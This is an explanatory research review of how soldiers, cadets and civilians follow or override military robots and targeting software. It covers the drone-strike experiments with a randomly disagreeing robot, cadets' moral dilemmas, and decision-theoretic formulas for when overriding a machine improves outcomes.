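# Whether people override or disobey military robots in combat: what the studies have found

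## What does it mean to override or disobey a military robot, and how is it measured?

A military robot is a machine that can move, search or fire with some independence from the person in charge of it. Armies also use targeting software, which only recommends what to strike. A person is supposed to be able to overrule either one. Researchers have tested this in experiments, field exercises and surveys, with soldiers, cadets and civilians who work beside a machine that is sometimes wrong. The results look contradictory, partly because researchers count different things as overruling the machine.

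American forces worked with both kinds of machine in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours when they attacked Iran on 28 February. One strike that day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. On 15 October, at Fort Knox in Kentucky, four driverless vehicles searched for targets while an operator could review what they found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone (Campbell and Slayton, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy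 targets*, 2026).

People disagree about whether a person in that position really controls anything. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough, Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Advice, supervision and command

"Override" covers several quite different acts. The easiest way to keep them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

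A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or a course of action, which should go ahead only if a person accepts it. To override the system is to reject its recommendation. Maven worked this way in Iran. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They add that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven with only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might object. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review a target is "exceedingly small".

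Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. To override it, the supervisor has to notice a problem and step in before the machine finishes. If the supervisor doesn't step in, the machine carries on, and an observer can't tell whether the supervisor trusted it or was distracted. The Fort Knox vehicles mixed supervision with advice, because they drove and searched by themselves but launching the drone required the operator's input.

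A machine can also give orders or lead the way. "Disobey" is strictly accurate only in these cases. A person disobeys by not doing what the machine orders, which usually requires no action. "Compliance" applies to both advice and orders, and means doing what the machine recommends or commands.

People care how much control the machine has. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* analysed 430 responses to an online survey that closed in October 2007. On average across roles such as sentry duty and reconnaissance, 85% of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier, 73% accepted a robot that a soldier controls as an extension of himself, and 51% accepted a robot that makes its own decisions about lethal force. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The survey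 also covered whether a robot should be able to refuse a human order, which is a separate subject from whether people refuse robots.

### Bias, aversion and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative.

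Both are tendencies, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove either one. An officer who follows a system that is right 19 times in 20 will eventually make a mistake by doing so, but following it may still have been the best policy available.

Overtrust is having more confidence in a machine than its performance justifies. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's reliability, so that people override it when it is wrong and not when it is right. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) measures trust as a ratio. If a machine gives an alert when it detects a target, a person should need less further evidence to conclude that a target is there after an alert, and more if there is no alert. The ideal size of that adjustment depends only on how well the machine detects targets. The ratio is the person's actual adjustment divided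 by the ideal one. A ratio of 1 means that trust is calibrated, a higher ratio means overtrust, and a lower one means too little trust.

Experimenters try to shift these tendencies by varying the machine's transparency (how much of its evidence, reasoning or uncertainty it shows) and its embodiment (whether it is physically present or only shown on a screen).

### One decision, some advice, a second decision

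Most of what researchers know about how people follow or reject a machine's advice comes from one experimental design, in which the participant makes a decision, sees the machine's recommendation, and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found this sequence in 20 of them.

In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and made right or wrong at random. Participants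 were then reminded of their first answer and could confirm or change it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants classify pictures as showing enemy combatants or civilians, while a robot disagreed with them at random. Because the disagreement was random, it carried no information about the picture. If people change their minds more often after the robot disagrees, the quality of its advice cannot be the reason, and its influence is the likely explanation.

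The basic measure is the reversal rate, the share of cases in which a person drops an initial decision after the machine disagrees with it. Some authors call a change of decision after advice a "switch". Compliance is a broader measure, which Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) define in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* as the percentage of a robot's recommendations that a person follows. A participant who already agrees with the robot every time has perfect compliance without ever yielding to it. Researchers value the first decision because it shows whether the person and the machine already agreed, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which they did.

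When a person and a robot disagree over a choice with two options, one of them must be right, and the person can either follow the robot or override it. That gives four possible outcomes, and researchers use more than one set of names for them.

| First decision | Machine's advice | Second decision | Name in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* | Name in Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance | Correct reject |
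| Right | Wrong | Reversed | Over-reliance | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Reversed | Correct AI reliance | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance | Algorithm aversion |

Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" more loosely than the definition above, because they apply it to a single trial. They partly make up for this by counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. They acknowledge that the measure in the last row is also imprecise, because a person who sticks to a wrong answer may distrust the algorithm or may simply feel sure of the answer.

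Percentages from such a table depend heavily on the denominator. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with civilians of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians by either measure, but comparing the 3.9% with a rate from another experiment that counted only trials with wrong advice would make the cadets look about twice as resistant as they were.

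In many experiments, people also report how confident they are in their decisions. The reversal rate doesn't count people who keep their answer but become much less sure of it. Experimenters can detect this influence if they ask about confidence both before and after the advice.

The design makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so it doesn't test what happens when the machine's answer comes first, as it does with software that draws up a list of targets. It also suits the study of advice much better than the study of supervision. In the aircraft experiment, every chance to correct an answer came with a recommendation, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission.

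### What people report and what they do

Trust in a robot is an attitude, while following or overriding it is behaviour, and the two are less closely related than one might expect. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Asking soldiers whether they trust a robot would cost far less than staging a mission and watching them, but their answers may not show whether they would follow or override it.

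Gurney and colleagues tested whether a popular twelve-item questionnaire on disposition to trust predicts compliance with a robot. They used data from three earlier experiments in which people filled in the questionnaire, then went from building to building and could follow or ignore a robot's recommendation at each. In two of the experiments, the score did not predict compliance. In the other, each extra point of trust went with about 5% less compliance. Whether a person followed the robot's first recommendation was a much cruder measure but a better predictor. In the experiment where higher scores went with less compliance, people who followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12% more for the rest of the mission. The first choice was still far from a perfect predictor, and in one of the experiments the statistical models fit poorly whichever predictors they included.

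That questionnaire's history partly explains its failure. Its designers built it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do, not what they actually bought. Gurney and colleagues found no publication that validated it for work with AI, although researchers in that field often use it.

A better questionnaire might narrow the gap between what people report and what they do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes earlier findings that a general propensity to trust does not predict reliance. It therefore asks about trust after each decision, on the hypothesis that trust at that moment is associated with accepting the next recommendation. Even if that link is strong, a person may overrule a robot they trust because of something they see through the window, or comply with one they distrust because they have only four seconds left. A trust rating doesn't record either action.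 Questionnaires are therefore good evidence of what people think about robots but poor evidence of how often they will stop one.

### When does overriding help?

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In Minab, by contrast, people relied too much on a machine, if the press accounts are right. A high override rate is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

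Take a choice with two options, such as combatant or civilian, so that rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let *a* be the share of cases the robot gets right, *f* the chance that the person overrides it when it is right, and *d* the chance that the person overrides it when it is wrong. The team is correct when the robot is right and the person leaves it alone, or when the robot is wrong and the person steps in:

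team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The robot alone scores *a*. The team beats it only if the errors the person repairs, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the correct answers the person spoils, *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If a robot is right 90% of the time, a person improves on its accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. For example, a person who catches 60% of the robot's errors fixes six of the ten it makes in 100 cases. If they also override 10% of its correct answers, they spoil nine, and the team scores 87%, worse than the robot alone. If they override only 5% of its correct answers, the team scores 91.5%. The team matches the robot when they override about 6.7%.

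The more accurate the robot, the higher the ratio must be. If the robot is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. If it is right half the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1, so any ability to tell good advice from bad is enough.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of team accuracy. In the example that scores 87%, the person overrides the robot in 15% of all cases. With that same override rate, the team could score anywhere from 75%, if the person caught none of the robot's errors, to 95%, if they caught all of them. Knowing the robot's average reliability isn't enough either. Someone who knows that it errs one time in ten, and therefore rejects one recommendation in ten at random, will score 82%. Their trust matches the robot's record, but the team does worse than the robot would alone, at 90%.

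*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar formula and reports figures from real, non-military decisions. It pools ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, with more than 41,000 human judgments. The AI was right 77% of the time. It correctly disagreed with people in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it wrongly disagreed.

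In this report's terms, participants who disagreed with the AI overrode its advice 66% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. That ratio of about 1.2 needed to be above 1.6 for their overrides to do better than always accepting the advice. Out of every 34 disagreements, they ended up with the right answer in about 17 or 18, compared with 13 if they had ignored the AI and 21 if they had always followed it. The advice helped them, but their overrides lost roughly half of the possible benefit. Berger and colleagues attribute this to two separate causes. People could not tell good advice from bad well enough, and they were too unwilling to take any advice. A commander who wanted better decisions would need to know which cause was at work, because urging people to be more or less sceptical does not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

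All of this treats every mistake as equally bad, which nobody does in war. Let a wrongful strike cost *C* times as much as a missed target, and look only at cases in which the robot recommends a strike, with *a* now the share of those recommendations that are right. An unnecessary override loses one target. A justified one prevents a wrongful strike and saves *C*. The condition becomes

*d*/*f* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*C*)

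With *a* at 0.9 and *C* at 10, the threshold falls from 9 to 0.9, and the person who lowered the team's accuracy to 87% now improves the outcome. In 100 recommended strikes, the robot alone would carry out ten wrongful ones, which count as much as 100 missed targets. With that person in charge, there are four wrongful strikes and nine missed targets, equivalent to 49 missed targets. Having this person in charge is better whenever a wrongful strike counts for more than one and a half missed targets. A threshold below 1 also means that never firing on the robot's advice, which would miss 90 targets, would be better than always firing on it.

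When the robot advises holding fire, overriding correct advice causes a wrongful strike, so the threshold is multiplied by *C* and rises from 9 to 90. The same officer ought to veto strikes readily but almost never order one that the robot advised against. If a study reports a single override rate for both kinds of advice, readers cannot tell whether its participants did this.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling targets from noise, can be used to set how strong the evidence should be before something is treated as a target. Meyer and Kuchar give the best threshold as β\* = *U*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Here *P* is the probability, before anyone looks, that a target is present, *U* is how many times worse a false alarm is than a miss, and β\* is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the target is real than if it is not. With even odds and a false alarm ten times as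 bad as a miss, the evidence should be at least ten times likelier if the target is real. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to a person working with an autonomous weapon, and allows the two to have different thresholds. An officer with a higher threshold than the system can therefore disagree with it even when both assess the evidence equally well, so some overrides will reflect a different weighting of false alarms and misses rather than a disagreement about the facts.

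Outside the military, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges with a risk score used in American courts. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the judges' own decisions were preferable to the score alone if a false positive counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative.

When the odds or payoffs change, people move their thresholds much less than they should in theory. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments that found this, some of them on military target detection. Machine advice can also move the threshold without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who received an AI recommendation were about as accurate overall as those who worked with a different design, but they came to require less evidence, which raises the risk of false accusations. In a targeting cell, the equivalent would be more strikes on the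 wrong people and fewer missed targets, leaving the accuracy score unchanged.

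## Do people let a robot change their decision about whether to kill?

In simulations, people often change their decision about whether to kill when a robot disagrees with them. Holbrook and colleagues asked people to decide whether to fire a missile from a drone while a robot disagreed with them at random. Participants changed their decision in 58% of those disagreements in one experiment and 67% in another. Because the advice was random, following it made their decisions much worse. It is less clear that they were unreasonable to follow it, or that they would have resisted the same advice from a person.

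### The drone experiments

In both experiments, a simulated drone flew itself to 12 destinations. Participants knew that some destinations held violent enemies, such as ISIS members, and that others held friendly civilians. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one at a time, for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The photograph itself gave no clue, so the task tested memory.

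Participants chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the robot gave its opinion, they chose and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire or withdraw. The robot also commented on their choices. It might thank a participant for changing their answer to agree with it, or question a decision to withdraw from a target that both had called an enemy. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

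The robot in the first experiment was RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall. It turned towards the photographs as if watching them, but it had no software for processing them. It agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether the participant was right or wrong. Before the trials, it had told the participant that it could process such images, that it sometimes made mistakes, and that the final decisions were the participant's.

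To make participants take the killing seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves. They also explained that enemies who survived would go on to harm civilians, so pacifism was not a safe choice.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
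| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer. Simply having a second chance to answer therefore doesn't explain the reversals.

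UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, reported that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%, but that drop applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the trials, accuracy barely changed. Across all 12 trials, it must have fallen to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Accuracy can fall below 50% when the robot disagrees because someone who is right 65% of the time and switches at every disagreement will be right in only 35% of those trials.

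Participants in the first experiment appear to have had some sense of when they were right. When the robot disagreed, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. These estimates assume that first answers were about as accurate when the robot went on to disagree as when it didn't, which they should have been because the disagreement was random. The same calculation for the second experiment suggests that participants gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, at 70% and 62%. In the researchers' own statistical model, however, people in both experiments held on to right answers more often. The published averages for the second experiment don't fit together neatly, so it is hard to say how well its participants could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

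### What made people give way

Participants who reversed their decision when the robot disagreed had been less confident at the start than those who kept theirs. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 in the first experiment and 50 in the second, compared with 66 and 67 for those who didn't reverse. Reversing did little to raise their confidence, which averaged 48 afterwards in the first experiment and 54 in the second, but they still went on to fire or withdraw based on the new decision.

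Even people who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed, and 8 or 9 points less confident when it disagreed. The rise is worrying because the robot's agreement was also random, and it made people more confident in answers that were wrong at least a quarter of the time.

In the first experiment, the 66 participants who shared a room with the robot were no more likely to reverse an identification or a decision to kill than the 69 who saw a life-size projection of it. Those in the room did rate the robot slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.86.

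Humanlike behaviour made a small difference. The second experiment used three robots, all on screen. One was the same humanoid, and another was a box with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third was the same box, but once the task began it gave its opinion only as text and didn't react to participants' choices. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the silent one. Conversation seems to have added three or four percentage points, and the humanoid body nothing more. The silent box, which is much closer to what targeting software looks like, had nearly as much influence as the humanoid.

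People's opinion of the robot's abilities mattered more than its looks. In both experiments, participants who rated it as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In the second experiment, participants also rated ability at this particular task from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), giving the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence, not solely from an urge to conform or obey. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had just spent 12 trials following it.

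Participants were also more reluctant to reverse a "civilian" judgment than an "enemy" one. This effect was small compared with that of the robot's disagreement, and it was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that in real decisions, people might resist bad advice more when it tells them to harm someone than when it tells them to hold back.

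### Is "overtrust" the right word?

The participants overtrusted the robot in the strict sense, because it answered at random and so deserved no confidence. But "overtrust" also suggests that they reasoned badly, and the reversals alone don't show that.

Suppose that a participant's first answer is right with probability *p*, and that the participant believes the robot is right with probability *q*. Suppose too that the two make their mistakes independently, that enemies and civilians are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so:

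P(robot right, given disagreement) = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is more than ½ exactly when *q*(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > *p*

A person should therefore switch whenever they believe the robot is more accurate than they are, however small the gap. Someone who puts their own accuracy at 60% and the robot's at 80% should expect the robot to be right in 73% of their disagreements. The average participant in the second experiment considered the robot more capable than themselves. Because a person's own accuracy varies from trial to trial, it makes sense to switch only when unsure, which is roughly what participants did. Given what they believed, a reversal rate of 58% or 67% isn't obviously too high.

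The calculation changes if a wrongful strike is again taken to be *C* times as bad as a missed target. If the robot says "enemy" and the participant had said "civilian", switching makes sense only if *q*(1 − *p*) > *Cp*(1 − *q*). For the person in the example, *C* must be below about 2.7. If the robot says "civilian" and the participant had said "enemy", a high *C* is a reason to switch. So people who think that killing a civilian is the worse mistake should be more reluctant to reverse a "civilian" judgment. The participants were only slightly more reluctant, but the researchers had told them that missing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

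Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who knows how accurate the person and the machine each tend to be. People over-rely on the machine if they side with it in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would. In the drone task, the rational decision-maker would know that the robot was guessing and would have no reason to side with it, so participants over-relied on the robot in more than half of their disagreements with it. Guo and colleagues also distinguish a wrong belief about the machine's accuracy from a poor choice given that belief. The participants' ratings suggest a wrong belief. If so, showing people the robot's test record should help more than requiring them to deliberate before they see its advice.

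Holbrook and colleagues would answer that participants had good reason to doubt the robot. It had said it could make mistakes, and it then disagreed with them half the time, so they could have worked out that it was faulty.

The admission of fallibility doesn't carry much weight, since a robot that is right nine times in ten is fallible too. The rate of disagreement is better evidence, though still weaker than it looks. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the chance that two independent judges with accuracies *a* and *b* will agree on a choice between two options:

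agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

This equals one half only if *a* or *b* is one half. From a long run of 50% agreement, one could therefore infer that at least one of the two was guessing, but not which one. Participants who rated their own ability slightly below "fair" had an obvious reason to suspect themselves.

Participants also had only 12 trials in which to judge the robot's accuracy. If a participant is right 72% of the time and knows it, six disagreements in those 12 trials are about 2.2 times as likely with a robot that guesses as with one that is right 90% of the time. If the participant believes their own accuracy is only 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence that the robot is guessing.

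A study by Pescetelli and Yeung gives the reply some support. They had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers of differing quality. Participants came to value the accurate advisers more, even when nobody told them which answers were right. The researchers explain this by saying that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. Someone who feels certain of an answer can lower their opinion of any adviser who disagrees with it. Participants in the drone task could have done the same, but their average confidence was about 55 out of 100, so they can't have felt certain very often.

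The reply does show that participants rated the robot above themselves without ever seeing one of its answers proved right. Holbrook told UC Merced that people see AI do something extraordinary in one domain and assume it will be just as good in another. The setting probably added to their trust, since most people would expect a robot in a university laboratory to work as claimed. Soldiers have much the same reason to trust equipment the army issues, and they can reason sensibly from that trust and still kill the wrong people.

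Neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison, so the reversal rates can't show that people trust machines in particular too much. A confident stranger might have changed as many minds, or more. Holbrook and colleagues accept that uncertain people tend to change their minds when anybody disagrees with them, but say the frequency of the reversals deserves attention. Kahn and colleagues did compare an algorithm with a human analyst in their aircraft experiment, though on a different task.

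### The same moral advice from a robot and from a person

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, did have human advisers, and they asked a moral question instead of a factual one. In their study, 62 American military cadets, aged 19 on average, spent three months working with an assistant in a realistic command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a humanoid robot called Furhat for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of assistant did the same work, including gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

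At the end, the cadets faced a dilemma adapted from *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022). In the original, country A is certain to defeat country B but can choose how. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians will die. If A bombs the population until 4 million civilians are dead, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose something in between, where every four civilians killed will save about six soldiers, so killing more civilians always lowers the total number of deaths.

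Tossell and colleagues turned this into five options. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers, killing about 6 million people, and option 5 sacrificed all the civilians, killing about 4 million. Each cadet answered three times, the first time before receiving any advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which favours option 5. After the cadet's second answer, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and the cadet answered again.

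With its first recommendation, the assistant was steering future officers towards something the law of war forbids. Guzmán and colleagues point out that the Geneva rules prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The median answer moved from option 2, which spares most civilians, to option 3, an even balance. The second recommendation reversed most of this shift. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and every cadet who changed at this stage moved towards protecting civilians. By the end, about two-thirds of the cadets gave the same answer as at the start. Roughly a third were more protective of civilians than at first, and only one was less so.

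The robot and the human look equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, but the groups were small. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's. Tossell and colleagues describe a test that could have shown whether any difference was too small to matter, but they give no result for it. The study found no sign that cadets resist moral advice from a robot more than from a person, but it did not establish that they treat the two alike.

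The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, and every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Some of the cadets who returned to their original answer may never have really changed their minds. The recommendations gave a reason (fewer deaths, or fewer civilian deaths) that could have persuaded people regardless of who gave it. One cadet with a human adviser wrote that they couldn't remember who the adviser was.

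### Distrusting a computer's morals

The cadets described the two advisers quite differently. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another objected that the robot was a program that saw only the end goal and had no knowledge of moral correctness. Others accepted that it had good information but not that it had good moral reasoning, and one cadet considered it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Some felt its advice lacked honour and empathy.

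Cadets with a robot adviser questioned whether it was entitled to an opinion. Cadets with a human adviser could be ruder, and one called the adviser an idiot. But they were disagreeing with the adviser's opinion, and none of them doubted that the adviser was capable of moral reasoning.

Many cadets rejected the first recommendation on principle, whichever adviser gave it. They wrote that civilians were innocent, while soldiers had signed up to fight. That argument wouldn't have worked in the version by Guzmán and colleagues, where all the soldiers are conscripts. Other cadets changed their decision but didn't fully follow the recommendation. One settled for the next best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

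Despite these complaints, cadets changed their decisions no less often with the robot than with the human. Some of those who distrusted the robot's morals refused to change, so this result doesn't show that distrustful cadets followed it anyway. Cadets who did change usually cited the adviser's argument and said that the new option meant fewer deaths. Simple deference to the adviser never accounted for more than 8% of responses, and was about as rare with the robot as with the human.

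An experiment with 165 people in Russia suggests that an AI influences people's moral decisions more when it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave participants dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which one death can prevent several. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, who all gave the same unpopular answer, four of them before the participant's turn. Others heard that answer from what they believed was an AI, but was really a set of recordings that a hidden assistant played. The supposed AI had clearly less influence when it gave only its answer than when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. With the reasoning, its influence was comparable to that of the group on the video call.

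Wolff likewise found that moral advice from an AI and from a human had about the same influence, across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably influenced people, but advice to maximise the number saved had little effect. The cadets, by contrast, readily shifted towards fewer total deaths, possibly because they had five options and could change their answer slightly, whereas people facing a yes-or-no dilemma can only keep their answer or reverse it.

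Even so, these quite different studies share a faint pattern. Participants in the drone task gave up "enemy" judgments more easily than "civilian" ones, Wolff's participants followed advice to respect a rule more than advice to override it for the greater good, and the cadets ended up slightly more protective of civilians than they began. Machines may be better at talking people out of killing than into it. The evidence is thin, though, because the effect in the drone task was small and the cadets always heard the case for protecting civilians last.

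### What people saw and what is right

The experiments don't support the idea that people defer to machines about facts but decide moral questions themselves, though some of the cadets described their own attitude that way.

People don't always defer to a machine about what they're seeing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian cadets and trainee officers play the gunner at a remote weapon. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger holding something like a rifle, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops, and had to decide whether to shoot. In some clips, labels like those of an object-recognition system named what was on the screen, sometimes wrongly. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. *The Influence of Vision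 AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the project, concludes that this holds at least in fairly simple situations, where people feel confident about what they can see.

The Australian cadets had less reason to doubt their own judgment than the participants in the drone experiments. They could watch the stranger for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had appeared for two-thirds of a second. The Australian labels also only named objects, whereas the robot in the drone experiments contradicted decisions that participants had already made and thanked those who changed their minds.

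In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The study by Tossell and colleagues had no condition without advice. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

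The drone experiments and the field study can't settle how much more people defer about facts than about morals, if they do at all. The drone experiments' figures for facts (58% and 67%) aren't directly comparable with the field study's figure for morals (49%), because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, whereas Tossell and colleagues counted every cadet, including those who already agreed with the advice. Extreme choices made up 39% of the cadets' first answers and were split almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, so close to a fifth of the cadets had already chosen option 5 and could not move any further. Without them, the share who moved is roughly 60%, in line with the drone experiments.

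That figure isn't really comparable either. A cadet who moved one step out of five had made a concession, whereas reversing a decision in the drone task meant switching between "civilian" and "enemy". Unlike the robot in the drone task, the cadets' assistants gave reasons. The cadets were also training to be officers and had known their adviser for three months. A fair test would give the same people the same adviser on both kinds of question, with a human adviser and no adviser for comparison.

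In practice, trusting a robot for intelligence may be hard to separate from trusting it for moral advice. Participants in the drone task reversed their decisions about whether to kill about as often as they reversed their identifications (62% and 58% in the first experiment, 67% for both in the second). Once they had accepted the robot's identification of who was in the building, they usually fired or withdrew accordingly. The robot never gave them a moral argument for killing anyone, so a cadet who would trust a machine for intelligence but not for moral advice could still be led to strike.

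## Do trained soldiers accept or reject a targeting algorithm's advice?

Soldiers seem harder to sway with an algorithm's advice than the students and online volunteers in the drone experiments. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software supplied the intelligence than when intelligence officers did. But researchers who report deference to algorithms have often measured different things from those who report aversion, and their findings conflict less when the rates are calculated with the same denominator.

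### The civilian baseline

The cadets can be compared with civilians who did the same aircraft identification task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only people in cities. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". In one of the nine conditions, participants received no recommendation and had to keep their first answer.

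Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations, including those that agreed with them. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If almost nobody changed their answer after the adviser agreed, as in the drone experiments, participants changed it in about 46% of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed. The comparable figures in the drone experiments were 58% and 67%. Civilians therefore changed their answers less often over aircraft than over drone targets, but the difference is much smaller than the 23% figure suggests.

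Participants also had good reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and hid no information, they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many either hadn't understood the task or weren't trying very hard, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. Participants who got every practice round right later changed their answer in 18% of rounds with the algorithm, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

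Of the four advisers, the tested human analyst changed the most participants' answers, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm changed more than the human did. Participants may expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than a half-trained person. Describing an adviser as tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Participants whose general trust in AI was above the median were noticeably more willing to follow a tested algorithm than one still in testing, but testing made little difference to those below the median.

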